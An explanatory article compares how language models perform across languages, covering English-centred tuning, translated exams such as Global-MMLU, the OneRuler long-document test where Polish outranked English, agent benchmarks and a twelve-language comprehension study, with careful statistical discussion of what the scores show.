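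An English-dominant corpus therefore doesn't have to cause this problem. Llama 3.1's pretraining data is an estimated 92% English, assuming the 70-billion-parameter version used the same mix as the smaller one. Marchisio and colleagues found that models with English-centred instruction tuning were more prone to the problem, and that tuning on several languages reduced it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) connects the problem to older transfer experiments, in which models fine-tuned in one language sometimes wrote in that language when tested in another.

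Even the better models had more trouble when the request and the answer had to be in different languages. When told in English to reply in another language, GPT-4o passed 92.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 passed 81.4%, though Llama 3.1 passed only 51.5% for Korean. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

English-only tuning doesn't always cause wrong-language answers. Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned a Llama 2 model on 15,000 English examples, and it scored 1.87 out of 2 for using the right language in French, Portuguese and Russian. Tuned instead on a different set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, it scored 1.27. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, also mattered. When it was too high, the model became too biased toward English and mixed languages, and when it was too low, some answers were off topic.

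A developer who tested only in English could easily have missed the failure. The model tuned on 1,000 examples scored 1.60 for helpfulness in English, not far below the other model's 1.77, but only 0.94 in the other languages.

English-only tuning is often enough when the model already handles the user's language well and only has to produce a number, a label or a command. For longer answers, or for a language like Swahili, examples in the user's language are worth including, and machine-translated ones can help with narrow tasks such as maths. A developer further training a model that already reasons well should probably also keep plenty of English questions in the training data and check that the model hasn't lost skills the new training doesn't cover.

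## Frontier models with almost no English advantage on translated exams

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used small models, and the results for the largest commercial models are very different. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, lists zero-shot scores on Global-MMLU, a translated exam, for the company's models as of November 2026. The scores are relative to each model's English score, which is set at 100%. Fable is the most capable of the four models and Haiku is the smallest.

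| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| French | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Chinese | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

The page also covers seven other languages, including Arabic, German and Japanese, and Fable 5.2 scores between 99.4% and 99.6% in all of them. On MMLU-ProX, some models from 2025 scored close to zero in Yoruba.

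### What is in Global-MMLU

The original MMLU dates from 2020 and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers often machine-translated it to test models in other languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on those translations in *Global MMLU*, which covers 42 languages including English. Professional translators worked on 14 of the languages and volunteers on 11, while the other 16 have only machine translations. The 14 languages in Anthropic's table are probably the professionally translated ones, since an earlier set of professional translations covered the same 14.

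Singh and colleagues also checked how much of the exam depends on knowing a particular culture. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people review each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half its reviewers thought it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. Overall, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, with 68% in the humanities and around 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. Every question in one subject, Moral Scenarios, requires the test-taker to apply American moral standards.

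This makes Fable's results more impressive in one way, because most writing about American law is in English, and the model can evidently use it to answer a question in Yoruba. But the exam has very little about Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live. Anthropic's table also combines the culturally sensitive questions with the rest. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting them separately, partly because the ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on those questions than on the others.

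### From relative scores to questions

The table gives no English scores, so converting the percentages into questions requires a figure from elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report the company published with that model in May 2026, gives an English score of 92.9%. If Fable 5.2 scores about the same, its English gap in Yoruba is:

92.9 × (1 − 0.985) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

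The Yoruba gap is 14 questions in every thousand, or about 200 on the full exam of roughly 14,000. In Spanish the gap is about 0.2 points, or 26 questions. Fable's true English score is probably a little higher than 92.9%, but even a perfect English score would put the Yoruba gap at only 1.5 points. Subtracting the 25 points a model would get by guessing lowers the Yoruba score relative to English only slightly, from 98.5% to 97.9%.

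A difference of 26 questions could easily be chance. The model might answer a few hundred questions correctly in only one of the two languages, and slightly more of those could be in English by luck. But English comes first for all four models. If the 15 languages were equal, English would have a 1 in 15 chance of coming first for any one model, and about a 1 in 50,000 chance for all four. The models share a developer and probably much of their training, so the real odds aren't that extreme. Still, something about the exam or the models favours English slightly, though not necessarily the models' skill in English.

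### Smaller and older models

The gap with English grows steadily from Fable to Haiku, but much more in some languages than in others. Haiku 5.5 scores only 1.9% lower in Spanish than in English, but 13% lower in Yoruba, which would be around 12 percentage points if its English score is near 90%. The claim that frontier models have no English advantage is therefore reasonable for Fable, but it would mislead a developer who picks Haiku to save money and has Yoruba-speaking users.

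Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Opus 4 scored 78.9% in Yoruba and 89.5% in Swahili, relative to English, and Haiku 3.5 scored 46.1% and 64.7%. Haiku 5.5, a small model, is now about level with the older, larger Opus 4 in most languages and well ahead of it in Swahili and Yoruba, the two languages where Opus 4 was weakest. This suggests that changes in training account for much of the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the older scores come from OpenAI's set of human translations, but differences in translation are unlikely to explain a rise from 46% to 87% in Yoruba.

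### Google's and OpenAI's models

Relative scores from one company's documentation are weak evidence about frontier models in general. The Opus 4.8 system card is more useful because Anthropic also tested a Google model and an OpenAI model and gave an English score for each. The card groups the other languages by how much digital text they have: 15 high-resource, 14 mid-resource and 12 low-resource. The last column shows the average English gap across all 41 languages.

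| Model | English | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource | Igbo | Yoruba | English gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 94.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 93.3 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 82.9 | 3.6 |
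| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.9 |

All three companies had a model that averaged within two points of its English score in languages such as French, Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it probably did not bias the comparison towards its own models, since they came out behind Google's.

Clear gaps remained between English and the low-resource languages in May. Opus 4.8 scored 10 points lower in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in English. The documentation's table includes only two of the 12 low-resource languages, and Igbo isn't one of them, so Fable's 98.5% in Yoruba may not be its worst result on the full exam.

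Scores also vary widely among low-resource languages. Opus 4.8 scored 90.4% in Sinhala and 89.3% in Amharic, which use non-Latin scripts, but only 82.9% in Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet. A tokenizer built mostly on English text should handle unfamiliar scripts worse than the Latin alphabet, so tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason for the low Igbo score.

Anthropic's later system cards make the gap harder to follow because they give an average over all languages without discussing English separately. The average was 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in June and 94.0% for Fable 5.1 in September. Still, Fable 5.1's average over 42 languages is higher than four of the five English scores in the May table, including Opus 4.8's.

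### Faulty translations and missing answers

A few bad translations could produce the whole gap that remains for Fable 5.2. Suppose a mistranslation makes a question impossible to understand, so that the model has to guess. It then gets 25% of such questions right instead of 93%, which costs it 68 points on each faulty question, on average. To produce a gap of 1.4 points, the share of faulty questions would have to be:

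1.4 ÷ 68 ≈ 2%.

So two faulty translations in every hundred would account for the gap in Yoruba. Three in a thousand would be enough in Spanish, and fewer than one in a hundred in most of the other languages. Error rates like these seem quite possible even with professional translators. Peter and colleagues found serious mistakes in the professionally translated MGSM, whose school maths questions are easier to translate than law or philosophy. Fable 5.2 may therefore have no English advantage on this exam, and the gaps in the table may come entirely from translation mistakes.

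Bad translation is a poor explanation for the weaker models' losses. Haiku 5.5's score fell by 13% in Yoruba while Fable 5.2's fell by 1.5%, presumably on the same questions, so most of the questions Haiku got wrong only in Yoruba must have been answerable. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 5 points in Igbo and Opus 4.8 lost 10, so at least half of Opus's loss probably comes from the model and not the translation. The models also did worst in different languages: Gemini in Kyrgyz, GPT-5.4 in Yoruba and Opus in Igbo. If bad translation were the main problem, they would probably have trouble with the same languages.

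A strong model may, however, be able to repair a bad translation by working out what the English must have been. It may also recognise the question, since MMLU has been public for years and copies could easily be in the training data. Memorising the English questions would widen the gap by raising the English score, but recognising them in translation would narrow it. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

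Anthropic also left out questions that the model didn't answer or that safety filters blocked. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind any one score, or up to 240 questions, which is more than the 200 or so that separate Yoruba from English. Some of the blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards on Fable in cybersecurity and biology, and MMLU includes a subject on computer security. Such filters probably remove similar questions in every language. But if the model failed to finish more often in Yoruba, leaving those questions out would inflate its Yoruba score. In the worst case, with 1.7% of the questions missing in Yoruba and none in English, counting the missing questions as wrong would roughly double the gap. Differences of a few tenths of a point between languages are therefore too small to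 interpret.

### An old exam with little room at the top

The models in the May table differ by 2.5 points in English but by more than 17 in Igbo. Sonnet 4.6 was 1.1 points behind Opus 4.8 in English and 11 points behind in Igbo. English scores on this exam seem to have nearly stopped rising, while scores in low-resource languages still have room to improve. Almost any progress then narrows the gap between English and those languages, even if the models keep improving in English in ways that the exam is too easy to detect.

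For example, the average gap between English and other languages fell from 3.6 points for Opus 4.7 to 2.6 for Opus 4.8, but the average score outside English rose by only half a point. The rest of the drop came from a slightly lower English score, a change that is probably not meaningful.

Mistakes in the original questions contribute to the ceiling. Xuan and colleagues had to clean up the English text of MMLU-Pro before they translated it, and a model will usually lose a point whenever the official answer is wrong, in every language. This barely affects the gap in percentage points, but it can hide how much more often the model fails. With the English score assumed above, Fable 5.2 gets 7.1% of the questions wrong in English and 8.5% wrong in Yoruba. Suppose that 6% of the questions have a wrong or disputable official answer, and that the model loses those points in both languages. Its real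 mistakes are then:

English: 7.1 − 6 = 1.1%
Yoruba: 8.5 − 6 = 2.5%.

The model would make more than twice as many real mistakes in Yoruba, although its relative score is 98.5%. The 6% is invented for the illustration, and the extra mistakes could come from the translation. Still, a relative score close to 100% on an exam where all the models score about 93% doesn't show that a model is almost equally reliable in both languages.

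A harder exam would help settle whether the gaps are small only because scores are close to the maximum. There is some evidence that strong models do nearly as well in other languages on harder material. On Han and colleagues' science questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost no gap, even though its English score of 86.5% was further from the maximum. So high scores probably make the languages look more equal than they are, but they don't seem to be the only reason for the small gaps.

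### Long reasoning and training data

Every score in Anthropic's current table comes from the highest effort setting, which lets the model write a lot of reasoning before it answers. This should help most in languages the model understands imperfectly, because it can translate the question, try different readings of a confusing phrase and check each option. Reasoning narrowed the average gap for Qwen3 30B on MMLU-ProX, though it barely helped in Wolof. Tests without written reasoning, including some on local culture, have found clearer English advantages.

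The table has no scores at lower effort, so it is hard to say how much of Fable's result depends on the effort setting. Comparing it with the May system card doesn't help much. In Yoruba, Opus 4.8 scored about 91% of its English result and Opus 5.5 scored 96.3%, but the two runs may have used different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic says only that the first had adaptive thinking enabled, where the model decides how much to reason, while the second used maximum effort. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model and some from longer reasoning. Most people don't use the highest setting for everyday questions because it is slower and costs more, so they may see a larger gap between English and other languages than the table shows.

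The model might also reason in English, since the exam only requires it to read Yoruba and choose a letter. This is fine for someone who only needs the right answer, but it means a high score is evidence that the model reads Yoruba well, not that it can reason or write in it.

More non-English training data is the obvious remaining explanation, and the hardest to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data as a mix of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is similarly general, and neither gives the share of any language. A developer could generate far more Yoruba text than people have put on the web, but nothing in Anthropic's system card indicates that it did this.

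In the pretraining experiments, the amount of text in a language and the size of the model mattered more than the share of English, so a company could close most of the gap between English and other languages while keeping its corpus 80% or 90% English. Fable's small gap therefore doesn't mean its corpus is less English than those of older models. If frontier corpora are still mostly English, which seems likely, English-dominant data doesn't have to produce a large English advantage on this kind of exam. It may still produce one in small models, or over languages with very little text.

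### Exams that did not start in English

Two other tests in the system cards depend less on translated American material. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU, the Multi-task Indic Language Understanding Benchmark, is meant to test knowledge grounded in Indian culture, and covers ten Indian languages and English.

| Model | Global-MMLU | MILU | INCLUDE |
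|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 90.5 |

Both models scored about the same on MILU as on Global-MMLU and nearly three points lower on INCLUDE. The lower scores could mean that the models know less about, say, Greek driving rules than about American history, that INCLUDE's questions are harder, or that more of its official answers are wrong. Because INCLUDE is a native test, it can't be used to measure an English gap, but scores around 90% on it suggest that the models' high scores don't come only from translated English questions.

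Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap to English is 1.9 points on MILU, close to its 2.1 points on Global-MMLU. MILU's ten non-English languages, which include Hindi and Tamil, have many millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online, so the result is little evidence about Igbo or Wolof. Anthropic also reported nearly the same average MILU score for Fable 5 (92.9%) and Fable 5.1 (93.0%), which suggests that MILU may soon be as uninformative about the best models as MMLU is.

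### Writing in the language

All of these exams are multiple choice, so a model could get full marks without writing a sentence in the language being tested. The Opus 4.8 system card acknowledges that they "may not capture real-world fluency, grammar, or cultural awareness". The Opus 5 system card says that the model's output quality varies by language but gives no figures.

Users would probably notice a remaining English advantage most easily in a model's writing. A reader of Yoruba only has to recognise a word, but a writer has to choose it, spell it with the right tone marks and know whether it suits a letter to a bank or a message to a cousin. A model could score 98.5% as high on a Yoruba exam as on the English version and still write Yoruba that reads like a translation from English. To measure this, a developer would need native speakers to compare texts without knowing which model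 wrote them, which is slower and more expensive than marking multiple-choice answers automatically.

Anthropic's advice to developers hints at where problems remain. The company recommends stating the response language instead of relying on the model to infer it, and asking for idiomatic speech, as if from a native speaker, to improve fluency. It also recommends using a language's own script. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters on their phones, and an exam in Devanagari or Arabic script doesn't measure how well a model understands that kind of writing.

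## The long-document test in which Polish beat English

People often give a model a contract or a whole book and ask about one detail. English-dominant training could matter more there than on short exam questions, because the model has much more text to keep track of. In *OneRuler* (2025), Kim, Russell and colleagues tested this in 26 languages. With the longest documents, models scored highest in Polish, and English ranked sixth. Several news outlets then reported that Polish was the best language for prompting AI, but the researchers had not tested that.

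### A number hidden in a book

Kim and colleagues wrote their instructions in English and had native speakers translate them into the other 25 languages. In most of the tasks, the model reads a long stretch of a novel into which the researchers have inserted an unrelated sentence, and then has to report what that sentence said. An English prompt asking for a hidden number has these parts, with "garden" and its number as examples:

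| Part of the prompt | Wording or content |
|---|---|
| Opening | "Please read and memorize the text below." |
| Document | Tens of thousands of words from *Little Women* |
| Sentence hidden in the document | "The special magic number for 'garden' is: 5081634" |
| Question | Which special magic numbers the text associates with "garden" |
| Way out | "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." |
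| Format | An instruction to put the answer between two tags |

This task has five versions. The simplest has one hidden sentence. Others add decoy sentences about different words, give one word several numbers, or include a question about two words at once. In the fifth version, the book has no number for the word in the question, so the right answer is "none".

Two further tasks use a long numbered list of words instead of a book. In both an easier and a harder version, the model must name the ten words that appear most often. This requires the whole list, so finding one sentence isn't enough.

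The documents came in four lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The longest holds nearly 100,000 words in English, about as much as a long novel. With 50 examples for each combination of 26 languages, seven tasks and four lengths, every model had 36,400 prompts to answer. But the score for any one combination is imprecise because it is based on only 50 examples. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score could be ten points too high or too low.

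### Polish first, Chinese near the bottom

The well-known ranking averages the scores of six models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on the five hidden-sentence tasks, at lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Polish scored 88% and English 83.9%, while Chinese came fourth from last with 62.1%. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, reported that Swahili, Tamil and Sesotho, a language of southern Africa, were at the bottom.

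A language's share of the training text did not determine its score. Polish beat English, and Chinese trailed Polish by 26 points even though it is the second-largest language in the estimated corpora of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, far ahead of Polish. English also did not come first in a comprehension test covering twelve languages.

The bottom of the ranking and the effect of document length fit the usual expectation much better. The gap between the five languages with the most resources and the five with the least grew from 11 points with the shortest documents to 34 with the longest. So a model that handles a page of Swahili fairly well may do badly with a book, and a test made of short questions won't reveal the problem.

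English had come out clearly ahead in an earlier test. In *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024) hid sentences such as "The special magic Paris number is: 2243738" in BBC news articles of up to 64,000 tokens. The best models found a single hidden number about 96% of the time in English and about 36% in Somali. When the documents contained three numbers and the model had to pick the largest, accuracy fell to 40% in English and 0% in Somali.

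The two tests don't really conflict. In both, models had more trouble with long documents in low-resource languages. Agrawal and colleagues compared English only with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Swahili and Somali, which all have fewer resources, and left out Polish, French and every other language that might have scored as well. Only Kim and colleagues compared English with other high-resource languages, and their evidence on whether English leads them is weaker than the ranking suggests.

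### One model and the word "none"

Much of Polish's lead over English came from one model. With 128,000-token documents, o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model set to do a lot of reasoning, scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. The other five models could have scored exactly the same in both languages, and Polish would still have led at that length by:

(92 − 67) ÷ 6 ≈ 4.2 points.

The published averages cover two lengths, so each language's average combines twelve scores, one for each model at each length. Removing only o3-mini-high's score at the longest length gives:

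Polish: (12 × 88 − 92) ÷ 11 ≈ 87.6%
English: (12 × 83.9 − 67) ÷ 11 ≈ 85.4%.

This one score accounts for almost half of the lead, which drops from 4.1 points to 2.2. If o3-mini-high did equally badly in English at 64,000 tokens, removing both of its scores would leave no lead. English might still not rank first, because leaving out the model would also change the averages of the other 24 languages. But there would be little reason to think that models in general find things more easily in Polish than in English.

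The model's trouble with the test in English also seems to have little to do with understanding English. Kim and colleagues found that many models, and o3-mini-high in particular, often answered "none" when the number was in the book. In Science in Poland's *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say*, co-author Marzena Karpińska says the researchers had expected scores of 100% in many languages. She says the models made mistakes especially when the prompt included a reminder that the answer might be missing.

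A model that says "none" too readily does well on one of the five tasks and badly on the other four. If o3-mini-high had a perfect score on the task where "none" is correct, its average on the other four would be:

English: (5 × 67 − 100) ÷ 4 ≈ 59%
Polish: (5 × 92 − 100) ÷ 4 = 90%.

The calculation assumes a perfect score, but it shows how a model that often gives up can appear to be weak in English. o3-mini did well enough on other English tasks that it is unlikely to know little English. Something about the English prompt or book probably made it quicker to conclude that the number wasn't there, but the results don't show what.

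Letting models say that there is no answer doesn't always hurt performance this much. Agrawal and colleagues also told models to respond "UNANSWERABLE" if the information was missing, and the best ones still found a single number in English about 96% of the time. Their test used other models, shorter documents and a different prompt, any of which could explain the difference.

False "none" answers are still a failure. Someone who asks whether a contract contains a penalty clause could be badly misled by a confident "none", in English as much as in any other language. But these answers should count against o3-mini-high, or against this kind of prompt, before they count against English.

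### Three thousand answers from one book

The averages look very precise. Six models answered 50 examples of each of five tasks at two lengths, so each language has:

6 × 5 × 2 × 50 = 3,000 answers.

If these were 3,000 independent measurements of how well models handle a language, the standard error of the difference between Polish and English would be:

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 3,000 + 0.839 × 0.161 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points.

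The standard error is roughly how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. Polish's 4.1-point lead over English is more than four times the standard error, which would normally make it highly significant. But Karpińska told Science in Poland that the difference was not statistically significant.

She is right to be cautious, because the answers aren't independent. They come from only six models, whose English results differed a lot. In the case above, o3-mini-high has a 25-point gap and the other five have none. The average gap is 4.2 points, but its standard error, treating each model as one measurement, is also 4.2 points, so the result is no evidence that a seventh model would do better in Polish.

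The test also used only one book per language. The Polish text was the third volume of *Nights and Days*, a family saga, while the English was *Little Women*, the Spanish *Don Quixote* and the German *The Magic Mountain*. Karpińska said the choice of books could explain why Polish did slightly better.

More questions about the same book can't fix this. They give a more precise score for finding sentences in *Little Women*, but they don't show how much the score would change with another English novel. Let σ be the typical variation in a language's average from one book to another, in points, and let *b* be the number of books per language. The standard error of the difference between two languages is then approximately:

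√(2σ² ÷ *b* + 0.9²).

With one book per language and an invented value of 3 points for σ, this comes to 4.3 points, which is more than the Polish lead. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to 4.2, but using ten books per language would reduce it to 1.6 with no extra questions.

Nobody has shown that the choice of books mattered this much. Agrawal and colleagues tried two kinds of English filler text, essays by the investor Paul Graham and news articles, and GPT-4 did equally well with both. That is some evidence against a large effect, but it covers only one model and one language, and two novels could differ in other ways. It is also unclear which language the choice of books would favour. *Little Women* appears in many places on the web, so a model may have nearly memorised parts of it, which could make an inserted sentence about a magic number easier to notice.

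Differences between the books are much less able to explain the growing gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Each group has five languages, each with its own book, so the books' peculiarities partly average out. If σ is 3 points, the books would add only about 2 points of standard error to a 34-point gap. The gap also tripled as the documents got longer, even though each language used the same book at every length.

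### Equal tokens or equal text

Kim and colleagues gave every language the same number of tokens, not the same amount of text. These are different because most languages need more tokens than English. If the French sentence about a train ticket is typical (19 tokens for GPT-4, against 13 in English), a French document of 128,000 tokens contains about as much text as an English one of:

128,000 × 13 ÷ 19 ≈ 88,000 tokens.

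The French reader would have read about two-thirds of the book that the English reader finished. The Polish documents probably also contained less text than the English ones, though the exact difference depends on the tokenizer, which differs for each model. Kim and colleagues' program takes the model's name as a setting when it builds the documents, so 64,000 tokens can cover more of the book for one model than for another.

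Comparing languages at equal token counts makes sense for studying how well a model uses its input, since the model searches the same number of tokens each time. But someone with a contract in both languages would want to know which version works better, and that requires comparing the same text in each language. If Polish needs 1.6 times as many tokens as English, the fair comparison is 80,000 tokens of English against 128,000 of Polish. Accuracy fell as documents got longer in every language that Agrawal and colleagues tested, so this comparison would probably shrink Polish's lead and might put English ahead.

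Tokenization therefore can't easily explain why Polish won. If splitting words into more pieces makes them harder to handle, it should have hurt Polish more than English. It could have helped Polish only indirectly, by leaving less text in the Polish documents.

Tokenization also does little to explain why low-resource languages did badly. Tamil probably needs extra tokens because of its script, but Swahili and Sesotho use the Latin alphabet and scored close to Tamil. Agrawal and colleagues chose only languages in the Latin alphabet, partly because tokenizers split them to a similar degree, and still found a 60-point gap between English and Somali. They think effective tokenization may have helped Vietnamese, which did relatively well when models had to compare several numbers. Tokenization may matter somewhat, but a lack of training text in the language better explains most of the gap.

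The gap for low-resource languages would probably be wider than 34 points if all the documents contained the same amount of text. The documents in those languages usually contained less text than the English ones, and the models still found less in them.

### Changing only the instructions

In the main ranking, the book, hidden sentence, question and instructions in each prompt are all in the same language. Polish could have come first because the models read the Polish novel well, because the Polish instructions were especially clear, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the document in one language and change only the language of the instructions.

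Kim and colleagues ran such tests for some combinations, for example a Korean book with English instructions. Accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the language of the instructions. That is large compared with a 4-point lead, so a poorly worded translation of the instructions, or one that makes "none" sound like the expected answer, could move a language several places in the ranking. Dey and colleagues found something similar with short texts, where a different Urdu instruction nearly halved Gemini Pro's English gap.

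In a preliminary test with GPT-4, Agrawal and colleagues also found that English instructions worked better than local ones for documents in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Somali, but not in Swahili. They used English instructions for the rest of their experiments, so the low Somali scores don't come from a bad Somali instruction. GPT-4 is now very old, however, and the result may not apply to current models.

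Neither team tested whether a person with an English document, or with no document at all, would get better answers by writing to a model in Polish. In the Euronews article *Polish to be the most effective language for prompting AI*, Bolanowski nevertheless presented the ranking as a list of the most effective languages for conversational AI. He also quoted a Facebook post in which the Polish Patent Office called Polish the most precise language for giving commands to AI. Polskie Radio reported that models perform best when prompted in Polish. Karpińska responded, "It is not true. We have not researched this at all."

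Notes from Poland was more accurate, since it mentioned the length of the documents, but it described Polish as the best language for "complex AI tasks". The ranking in fact comes from the simpler tasks, which Karpińska compares to using Ctrl+F, the search command in a text editor or browser. It excludes the word-counting tasks, which require the whole document and on which performance dropped sharply.

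Both articles also said that the models had received the same inputs in all 26 languages, although the test used a different book for each language. They disagree on the order of the languages. Bolanowski lists French second and Russian fifth, while Notes from Poland puts Russian second.

These models found hidden sentences about as well in Polish as in English, so the test should somewhat reassure people who write in Polish about Polish documents. It gives English speakers no reason to translate their prompts into Polish, which would risk mistranslation for no known benefit.

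### Long documents and newer models

The models in the ranking date from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published rerun of the test on models from 2026. A rerun could show whether o3-mini-high's trouble with English was specific to that model. A rerun with several books per language, or with translations of the same book, could also separate the effect of the language from that of the text.

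The nearest follow-up is *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test that includes GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its tasks include choosing a missing word, filling in a paragraph, summarising and translating, so it covers much more than search. Models did well with words but poorly with larger units of text. Large open models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages, but closed models did clearly better in lower-resource languages, especially against small open models. This supports the finding that models handle long documents worse in low-resource languages, but *MGAL* doesn't test whether Polish beats English.

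English does have a clear lead in a recent test of newer models, though it tests agents rather than the reading of long documents. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares how often seven agents complete the same scenarios in English and in ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English. When each agent had three attempts and needed to succeed only once, the average gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for a smaller Qwen model.

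On Global-MMLU, the average English gap was 2.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 for Opus 4.7. The languages and scoring differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the same model can have a small gap on a multiple-choice exam and a much larger one when it has to carry out a task. On the tasks, Opus 4.7's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 when it had to succeed on all three attempts. It could often complete a task in another language, but much less reliably than in English.

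Translation may account for some of this. Agents from both the Gemma and Qwen families lost more points when Qwen had translated the scenarios, because its translations were worse. The gap didn't depend on whether an agent's own family had done the translating, so the agents weren't simply benefiting from a familiar style. Kim and colleagues largely avoided translated documents by using a novel written in each language, at least for the languages whose books Karpińska names. But because the novels differ, their Polish and English scores aren't a matched comparison.

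## A comprehension test in twelve languages where English was not the best

Short texts are easier to match across languages than novels. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models and native speakers the same short scenarios in twelve languages, with a yes-or-no question about each. English ranked sixth for one model and eighth for another, while Spanish was in the top two for all three models.

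### Who deceived whom

The items test whether a reader can keep track of who did what to whom. In one, the scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The right answer is yes. The sentences use common words and have names instead of pronouns, so much of the difficulty in this item comes from the switch from "deceived" to "was deceived by".

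The test has 40 of these items, which come from an earlier English test, plus two attention checks. Native-speaker linguists adapted the items into 11 other languages. They stayed close to the English but sometimes had to change a verb. In Russian, for example, "was helped" became "was saved", because the Russian verb for "help" has no passive.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had to answer in one word. Moskvina and colleagues ran each model 40 times per language, to match the 40 native speakers they recruited for each language. In each run, the model answered every item three times. Excluding attention checks, each model gave 4,800 answers per language (40 items × 3 answers × 40 runs).

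The table shows estimated accuracy in per cent, with languages ordered by the average of the three models. The estimates come from a statistical model and are for an item of typical difficulty, so they can differ from the actual percentage of correct answers.

| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
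| Russian | 81 | 91 | 90 | 97 |
| German | 87 | 82 | 88 | 94 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| Dutch | 77 | 89 | 85 | 95 |
| Turkish | 78 | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Chinese | 89 | 86 | 73 | 97 |
| Arabic | 77 | 79 | 74 | 95 |
| Greek | 72 | 66 | 63 | 94 |
| Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 | 98 |

On average, Grok-3 scored 8.5 points higher in English than in the other 11 languages and GPT-4o scored 0.6 points higher, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.4 points lower. Grok-3's scores in its five best languages (Spanish, Italian, Russian, English and Dutch) showed no statistically significant differences. English was clearly behind the best languages for the other two models.

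People did better than the models nearly everywhere. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where the difference was not significant.

### Right answers and consistent answers

Moskvina and colleagues also measured consistency, counting a person or a model as consistent on an item if all three answers were right or all three were wrong. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages and about as consistent in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent than people in six or seven languages (the paper's text and supplementary table differ on Dutch) and less consistent only in Greek. GPT-4o was more consistent than people only in Spanish, matched them in English and Catalan, and was less consistent in the rest.

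A model can be consistent without being accurate. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's estimated odds of being consistent were more than a thousand times those of native speakers, which means it almost never switched between a right answer and a wrong one. But its accuracy was 51%, so it must have got many items wrong every time. Someone who repeated a question to check its reliability would have been falsely reassured.

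### Closeness to Spanish

To explain the differences between languages, Moskvina and colleagues fitted a regression for each model. It predicts the odds of a right answer from how much a language's vocabulary differs from Spanish and from English, how many speakers it has and whether it uses the Latin alphabet. They also tried grammatical differences and the average of grammatical and vocabulary differences, but kept vocabulary because it usually fitted slightly better.

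The table shows how the odds of a right answer change when a language is one standard deviation further from Spanish or English and everything else stays the same. The multipliers are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Further from Spanish | Further from English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 0.55 | × 1.10 |
| Grok-3 | × 0.67 | × 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | × 0.68 | × 0.93 |

For example, if GPT-4o gets 90% of answers right in one language, its odds of a right answer are 9 to 1. In a language one standard deviation further from Spanish, the odds would be about 5 to 1, or 83% right. Distance from English made much less difference, and GPT-4o did slightly better in languages further from English.

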